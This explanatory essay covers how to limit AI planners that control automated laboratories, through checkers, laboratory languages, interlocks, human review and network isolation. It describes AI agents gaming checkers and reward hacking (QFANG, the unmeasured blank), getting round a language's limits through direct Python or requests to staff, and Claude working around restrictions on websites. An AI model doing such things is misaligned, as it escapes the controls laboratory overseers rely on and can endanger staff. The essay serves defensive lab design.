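Even a complete history records what happened but not why. Computer scientists have studied this problem in privacy law, which often allows an organization to use personal data for some purposes but not others. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives the example of a hospital doctor who sends a patient's record, including an X-ray, to a private practice that the doctor owns. The doctor may want a diagnosis from a special test the practice offers, but may also want the fee. The hospital's auditor sees the same action in either case.

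Tschantz and colleagues argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Because the purpose depends on the plan, an auditor who sees only the actions can never be sure what the purpose was.

The auditor can sometimes rule a purpose out. In their method, the auditor models the situation and scores each action by how well it serves a permitted purpose. Software then finds the plans with the highest expected score, leaving out steps that contribute nothing. If none of those plans contains the doctor's action, it was not for that purpose. For example, the practice's test works only on X-rays, so a doctor who sent the record before taking the X-ray cannot have sent it for the diagnosis.

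A laboratory could use the same reasoning. If a customer's stated purpose is to measure the strength of a blue dye, a reviewer can ask why the protocol includes a step that freezes half the dye, since freezing does not help with the measurement. Comparing the steps with the stated purpose is a better test than checking that the purpose field contains text. But a protocol that fits the stated purpose may fit others equally well. For example, the same dilution steps could be used to measure the dye or to test whether the pipettes are accurate.

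The method also requires knowing which plans serve the purpose best. Doctors often know this for a common injury, but research laboratories run experiments because nobody knows the answer yet. A capable planner may have a good reason for a step that the auditor's model does not include, and the auditor would then object to some of the planner's best ideas.

### Satisfying a rule without meeting its intent

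Suppose a laboratory wants its colour measurements to be reliable, so its checker requires a *blank*, a well with water and no dye, on every plate. A planner adds a well of water and never measures it. The protocol passes, but the blank doesn't make the measurements any more reliable. The laboratory can add a rule that the robot must measure the blank, but the planner can then measure it and leave the reading out of the calculation.

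A planner can get a bad draft accepted without intending to, because a verifier loop ends as soon as the checker accepts, even if the planner has only guessed a missing value. Suppose that of 100 first drafts, 60 are good, 10 pass the checks but don't do what was intended, and 30 fail. About 14% of the accepted drafts (10 of 70) are bad. If the planner then revises the 30 failures until they pass but truly fixes only half of them, 25% of the 100 accepted drafts are bad.

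A similar problem can arise when developers train a model against fixed rules. Liu and colleagues rewarded QFANG for each step that matched the published procedure and penalized extra steps. They warn that a penalty of the wrong size can make the model's procedures too long or too short, and that the model may learn to overuse types of action that earn points easily. They added two corrections to reduce this *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

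A more capable planner could make fewer of these mistakes, because it is more likely to understand what a rule is for. It could also get better at finding the easiest change that passes the checker. Its training and instructions affect which of these happens, and the checker's results don't show which one did.

In Rachel, the checker kept reactions that broke its rules out of the final routes. When the checker lacked evidence about a reaction, the model decided whether to use it. On the difficult targets, the model selected 247 proposals with missing evidence, and 246 ended up in its routes. This is reasonable for a chemist exploring new reactions, but it means that the model's judgement, rather than the checker's, determined much of the result.

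A laboratory might try to reduce this pressure by reporting only whether a protocol passed. When Li and colleagues hid the detailed explanations, GPT-5.5 still completed 18 of the 25 difficult routes, down from 24, so the restriction made an honest planner less productive without stopping a capable one.

### Limits that do not depend on the planner

The strongest limits make T empty for a physical reason. Ordinary chemical reactions rearrange atoms but do not turn one element into another, so if no bottle, vessel or gas supply in the laboratory contains fluorine, no sequence of permitted steps can make a fluorine compound, however good the planner is.

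The same limit would prevent the Chemputer from making rufinamide, the anticonvulsant in its first demonstration, because the molecule contains fluorine. A closed reagent list always excludes useful molecules along with any that the laboratory wants to avoid. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) counts a target as solved only if every starting material is in a combined catalogue of 39,684,411 purchasable chemicals. A laboratory with 2,000 bottles has about 0.005% of that number.

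*RetroTAC* (2026), a study of how hard it is to make PROTACs (molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein), finds that the quality of the planned routes depends mainly on the collection of starting materials. Most of the molecules needed a search no more than six reactions deep, and according to the study, deeper searches would probably not solve many more. Beyond some point, then, a small collection of starting materials limits planners more than too little searching does.

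A short list of permitted reagents still allows a lot of chemistry. Fifty reagents can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each product can become a starting material for the next reaction. Whoever writes the list has to consider what a good chemist could make from it in several steps, and stop customers from adding to it with their own samples.

A more capable planner also cannot make up for missing equipment when the result really needs it. Without its low-temperature module, a Chemputer would lose the ability to run nearly a third of the procedures in Mehr and colleagues' analysis. But Liu and colleagues report that QFANG designed a 50-kilogram manufacturing procedure without chromatography, a common purification method, so the lack of a chromatography unit would not necessarily rule out a pure product. The limit disappears if staff carry out the steps the machines cannot,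 as *LabCompiler* arranges.

An *interlock* is a device that blocks a dangerous action at the machine, such as the switch that keeps a centrifuge from spinning with its lid open. *Safe-SDL* recommends putting the last layer of protection on dedicated hardware that runs formally verified control software. This layer blocks any command that breaks its limits, even if the planning software has approved it. For example, a planner cannot override a heater's fixed maximum of 60 °C, but that limit also rules out boiling a mixture in toluene at about 110 °C, which many ordinary syntheses require.

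Interlocks are most reliable when the physical event they block is itself the danger. A 60 °C maximum prevents a flask from overheating, but it is much weaker as a way to prevent somebody from making a certain product, because a capable planner may know a reaction that works at 40 °C.

A human reviewer can consider an experiment's purpose and products as well as its physical events. Tobias and Wahab recommend that a responsible person approve every experimental plan and all the code that will run, and that the system block any changes after approval. They also want a supervisor who can stop an experiment, for example if the AI tries to hide or falsify details. To make review easier, they ask developers to provide visual symbols and short plain-language summaries.

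No planner can skip the approval step if the software enforces it, but whether the reviewer will decide well is less certain. *Safe-SDL* warns that people who have to watch too much information become less vigilant, and recommends displays that highlight unusual events and decisions. A summary written by the planner may also be misleading or incomplete, so the reviewer needs an independent way to check it against the protocol.

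Review also takes time. At five minutes per protocol, one person needs 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to review 1,000 protocols, and a planner can write them in much less time. The laboratory can either review a sample and run the rest unchecked, or make the planner wait.

More reviewers would reduce the delay, but they might still not understand the best plans. Approving a plan that nobody can explain means trusting the planner, so the review no longer limits it. Reviewers could keep the limit by rejecting such plans, but the laboratory would then lose the unexpected experiments that were a main reason for using a capable planner.

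## When the language is not the only way to reach the machines

A laboratory language restricts an agent only if every command to the machines has to pass through it. Many agents have another route. An agent might submit XDL files through an approved tool and also have a Python session on a computer on the same network as the robot. If the agent writes a program that connects directly to the heater, the XDL compiler never receives the command and cannot reject it.

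If an agent can control the machines through both the language and Python, its action space is the union L ∪ P, where L is the set of physical actions it can order through the language and P is the set it can order from Python. Suppose the language limits the heater to 60 °C, but the heater accepts up to 300 °C from any program that connects to it. Lowering the language's limit to 50 °C makes L smaller, but the agent can still heat to 300 °C from Python.

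*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one very thin layer at a time. The machine's control software runs in LabVIEW and receives commands over a network from a Python interface with a small set of operations. An agent that can only use this interface is limited to those operations. If the agent can also run its own code on the same network, it could try to contact LabVIEW directly, and only the network's settings and passwords would stop it.

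### What recent agents have written

The largest of the recent projects used one of the narrowest interfaces. In GPT-5's protein experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, the model filled in a JSON file for a 384-well plate, listing the reagents and volumes for each mixture. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* explains that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures. Software checked each file against a *schema*, a set of rules covering the plate's layout, the control samples, the number of repeats, the available reagents and their permitted volumes. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed these checks.

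OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. All were variations on one procedure, in which the robots combined the ingredients, incubated the plate and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 could not have ordered the dye dilution this way, because the file lists ingredients for each well, not transfers between wells.

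The researchers restricted GPT-5 mainly so that it would explore the biology instead of writing and debugging robot procedures. They also had a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, score some of the designs, but could not establish that higher-scoring designs worked better.

Google's VERID, presented in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (Google Research, October 2026), gives agents more freedom. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent writes a *command block*, a short program for one stage of an experiment, and submits it through a function call. VERID keeps a digital twin that records the position and contents of every well, bottle and pipette tip. Before a run, the software copies the twin and tries the block on the copy. It rejects a block that would pipette into a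 plate with its lid on, overfill a well or run out of tips. It repeats the check against the latest state just before the robots start. The twin carries over between blocks, so VERID can reject a block that draws from a well an earlier block emptied.

In one experiment, VERID's simulator stopped the agent from lowering eight pipette tips into a trough, because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the new plan passed. But mixing the dye left a film inside those seven tips, and each later delivered about 41% too much. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, was accurate but looked faulty because its reading was lower than the others. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry, which moved the low reading to that tip. The simulator does not model films of dye, so it could not have predicted the problem.

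Another VERID experiment was a longer version of the blue dye dilution. Each of 11 steps should have halved the concentration, but for three of the four dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. At 1.5 per step, well A6 in the six-well example would contain C/7.6 instead of C/32. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching a side-view video found that the tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed through the depth of the liquid, which brought the average factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

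VERID's rules also cover chemicals that react dangerously, but Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water, so their experiments did not test those rules. Screening for hazardous DNA is a proposed extension.

ProtoPilot uses general-purpose code throughout. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns a scientist's request into a detailed procedure and then into Python that calls the robot manufacturer's software library. Before a run, three checks confirm that the Python is well-formed, that its values match the procedure, and that the manufacturer's software can export the program. The last check catches impossible volumes, unsuitable plates, and two items assigned to the same position.

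Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoPilot on 294 tasks they derived from 98 expert-approved protocols, and 96.6% of its programs passed all three checks. The best general-purpose model, Grok-4.3, reached 35.0%. ProtoPilot also wrote programs for robots from four manufacturers, and 29 to 31 of the 34 tasks passed on each.

Acceptance is weaker evidence of safety. ProtoPilot's average score for biological safety, on a separate scale, was 87.8%. If every accepted program had been perfect and every rejected one had scored zero, the average would have been 96.6%, so some accepted programs must have lost marks for safety.

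Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), released as a research preview in August 2026, works closer to the equipment. Each device has a *driver*, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own commands. The device's owner can add facts in plain English, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol, from a command line or in code files.

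The small number of command types hardly restricts the agent, because "set" can apply to any adjustable value on any connected device. The restrictions have to come from limits in the drivers. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the driver, the device or other software enforces them. If only the driver enforces them, an agent with a command line might get around them by starting the manufacturer's original control program.

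*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* describes how Google's Co-Scientist planned work for a semi-automated deposition furnace, which grows thin materials from gases, and how Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted the growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment. One run produced a layered material that resembled the target, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. Haozhe Wang of Duke University, who worked with Google, told the Chinese journalist Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that people were still very important and that the process was not a fully closed loop.

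*Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes a different platform, where Gemini 3.5 Flash writes the control code itself. The agent also produces a JSON outline of the devices, the order of operations, the settings and the waiting times. Scientists can read the outline more easily than code, but checking it is useful only if the code does the same thing. The laboratory therefore has to either generate the code from the outline by fixed rules or compare the two.

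### Code running beside the approved interface

Most planners need to analyse data, and developers usually give them Python for this. Coscientist had a Python command separate from its command for experiments, and customers of Emerald Cloud Lab can use the whole Wolfram Language. Such code does not weaken the laboratory's limits as long as it cannot contact a device.

VERID is designed to keep the agent's general computing tools separate from the laboratory machines. Its agents have Python, scientific software and a command line, but the command line can reach only the agent's workspace, the results of its tools and a shared store of knowledge. To move any liquid, the agent has to use the function that checks and submits command blocks. This separation depends on the sandbox that confines the agent's code. If the sandbox has a flaw, or somebody stores a robot's password in the workspace,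 the agent may gain another way to reach the machines.

Code that cannot reach a device can still spoil an experiment. From the fourth round of the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 had a computer, internet access and the schema. In one design, its program converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The robots prepared a plate whose wells contained glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients, and the plate produced no protein. The file had passed the checks, which shows that the schema did not require a workable mixture.

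Giving a planner a copy of the checker is sensible because the planner can then correct mistakes before submitting a design, but the laboratory must still run its own copy on every design it receives.

### Permission to add commands and devices

Some new commands only combine old ones. An XDL blueprint packages steps that the planner could have written out separately. Claude did something similar with MHS. It learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that repeats the alignment with one command. Without the script, Claude would be slower, but it could still send the same commands to the laser.

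A new binding or driver can add physical actions. Suppose a pipetting robot has a small heater, but the laboratory's language has no heating step. No protocol can use the heater until someone writes a binding for it. A planner that is allowed to write bindings can do this in a few lines, and every later protocol can then heat samples.

ProtoPilot's *skills* make this harder to manage because they change while the system is in use. They are reusable routines for filling in missing values, arranging samples and writing commands for particular instruments. ProtoPilot creates new ones, tests them and revises them after errors or poor results. A new skill gives ProtoPilot's agent little extra power because the agent already writes Python for the manufacturers' libraries. In a laboratory with a restricted language, however, a skill that called the manufacturer's library directly would act as a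 new binding. The agent's tests might show that the skill works, but somebody else would have to decide whether to allow it. A review of the existing skills would also not cover those added later.

Agents can learn from experience without gaining new commands or equipment. Delley and colleagues asked VERID's agents to identify mixtures of dyes from photographs, using a limited number of wells and tips. One agent finished with an error score of 307, where zero is perfect, and wrote notes on its mistakes, such as adding volumes too small to measure reliably. Its successor read the notes and scored 58 in the next challenge. Agents that had only one round of experiments did not improve, scoring 142 and then 162. These are single runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

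A planner can also gain options by recommending them to the staff. GPT-5 recommended so many extra reagents in its laboratory notes that the researchers asked it to rank them. They bought the commercially available ones and added them to the permitted list, and several ended up in the best mixtures. The staff made every decision, but the planner's suggestions still influenced what was added.

MHS raises a similar question about safety limits. Owners can write a device's description themselves or have an agent interview them and write it. The agent can save them a lot of work, but it might record a maximum of 300 °C when the owner said 30 °C. Later agents would then receive the wrong limit and have every reason to trust it. Someone who knows the device should check the description before anyone uses it.

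### Steps that people carry out

Human operators can run experiments that an automated system's written rules would reject. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when GPT-5 gained access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the amount of water to a negative number. The technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, with a slightly larger total volume.

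The project's paper describes a similar case, possibly the same one. Each 20-microlitre reaction contained 5 microlitres of cell extract, 2 of DNA and 2 of a basic buffer, which left 11 for the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. In one design, the model tried to override the 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more reagents. If it had used all of that space, the well would have held 22 microlitres once the robot added the buffer. The researchers changed the schema to prevent the error from recurring.

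The technicians' decision was harmless and probably saved useful data. A machine that followed the rules strictly would have rejected the order. But if operators often repair invalid orders, the planner can get results from instructions that the checker was supposed to reject. The laboratory can avoid this by running the corrected order through the checker again and recording who changed it.

People also carry out work that the robots cannot. The cheapest protein in the project, at $422 per gram, came from a mixture that the researchers tested by hand in small tubes. The mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. Anyone judging from a list of what the robots can do would therefore have underestimated what GPT-5 could achieve with the staff's help.

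An agent is least restricted when it can send messages to the staff. It can ask an operator to warm a bottle to 80 °C even if the laboratory's language sets a maximum of 60 °C. The operator may refuse, but may also assume that the software has already approved the request.

Operators also have limited attention. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes graduate students at Berkeley's A-Lab who receive an alert at night when a rack jams, then log in from bed to fix it. Someone doing this can clear the rack but is unlikely to also review the purpose of the experiment. The laboratory can keep human work within the language's limits by generating the operators' instructions from the approved protocol, as Emerald Cloud Lab does, and treating any other request from the agent as a new protocol.

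### The three interfaces compared

The table compares the interfaces on the assumption that the agent has no other route to the machines.

| | Function calls | Laboratory language | General-purpose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of experiments | Anything the planner can build from the menu | Anything the language's steps can describe | Almost anything the connected devices can do |
| Effort to add a device | Write a function or driver | Write a binding, and sometimes add a step to the language | Install the manufacturer's library, or write one |
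| Moving an experiment to another laboratory | Easy if both offer the same functions | Easy if both machines support the same steps | Often requires a new version for each manufacturer |
| Checks before the run | Each call, but not the whole series | The whole protocol | Trial runs, limited analysis of the code and the manufacturer's own checks |
| Examples | The atomic layer deposition tool | XDL and Autoprotocol | ProtoPilot |

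Several systems combine these approaches. GPT-5's plate file at Ginkgo is like a laboratory language with only one procedure. VERID accepts programs through function calls and checks them by simulation. MHS lets an agent control the same devices through either function calls or code, so an operator who checks only the function calls would miss whatever the agent does in a code file.

Many machines also have a specialized language already. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that wrote recipes in a mirror-coating machine's native format, constrained by a fixed schema. The researchers judged the mirrors by how well they reflected X-rays. Using an existing format avoids the work of designing a language, but it ties the recipe to one kind of machine.

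AI has weakened one of the main arguments for laboratory languages, that they save people from rewriting an experiment for every robot. ProtoPilot can write a separate program for each of four manufacturers' robots, and these programs pass the initial checks about nine times in ten. Somebody still has to check every version, whereas an XDL file lists the same steps wherever it runs. As models get better at rewriting programs, being able to check one readable protocol becomes a more important reason to use a language than portability.

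### Why developers often choose general code

General code suits laboratories whose equipment keeps changing. The developers of the Gemini 3.5 Flash agent point out that materials scientists regularly change the number, type and arrangement of their devices, and the control code has to change each time. A laboratory language would need new bindings and perhaps new steps, but a model can rewrite general code in minutes. Anthropic says that MHS cuts the time to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

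Code can also respond faster than a language model. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used MHS to let an agent develop a controller for a laser that has to stay at a very precise frequency. When the laser drifts, the controller restores the right frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. A planner making a function call for every adjustment would be too slow for much of this work, and XDL has no steps for tuning a laser.

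Designing a language takes work before the first experiment, whereas a developer who uses Python starts with existing libraries and a model that can already use them. The drawbacks of Python appear later, when somebody wants to know what a program might do or which devices it can reach. General code is a reasonable choice for a supervised robot that handles food colouring, but it becomes harder to defend when the same program controls hazardous materials overnight.

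### Putting the limits outside the agent's reach

An agent with no harmful intentions may still look for another route to the machines, because it can treat a blocked command as a problem to solve. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Disabling the other routes is therefore a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to use them.

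The laboratory needs a controller that the agent cannot modify, and the devices must accept commands only from that controller. The agent's code should run on another computer, without the devices' passwords or a network connection to them. The agent must also have no access to the manufacturers' control programs, remote desktop connections or maintenance ports. Some instruments accept commands from any program that connects to them, so the laboratory has to put them on a separate network.

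The agent must also be unable to change the information the controller uses to make decisions, including hardware graphs, schemas, safety limits, bindings and records of what each container holds. In VERID, for example, an agent that could edit the digital twin could record water in an empty well, and the simulator would let it draw from that well. The agent can still suggest corrections, but a person or an independent measurement should confirm them.

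The controller has to run exactly what the checker approved. In VERID's supervised runs, an operator's approval applies only to the script that passed verification, so the agent cannot get approval for one script and run another. A second check just before the run covers changes in the laboratory, such as a lid that somebody has put on a plate.

If the checker stops working, the controller should normally refuse new commands, but blocking every action could be dangerous. When a reaction is giving off heat, for example, the controller must still be able to run the cooler and stop adding reagents. It therefore needs a small set of emergency actions that work without the checker or the agent.

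A laboratory can test whether the language's restrictions can be bypassed by using something harmless, such as an indicator lamp that the language does not allow the agent to switch on. Testers, or the agent itself, can try to light it by connecting to it directly, changing a limit, writing a new binding or asking a technician. If the lamp lights up, the laboratory has found a way around the restrictions, but if it stays dark, the testers may still have missed one.

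Governments may impose some requirements. The Next Web reports that the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. That could affect a laboratory that uses a model to decide when to stop a robot arm, though a fixed speed limit in ordinary software might not count as AI-based.

These measures would remove some of the convenience that makes general code attractive. An agent that can connect a new instrument in an hour would have to wait for someone to review the driver. One compromise is to let the agent develop drivers and control programs on a simulator or a disconnected device, and have staff review and install the finished version. For QuEra's laser, a person could review the controller once, then let it make rapid adjustments within fixed limits. Each later change would need another review, so laboratories that change their equipment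 every week would lose the most time.
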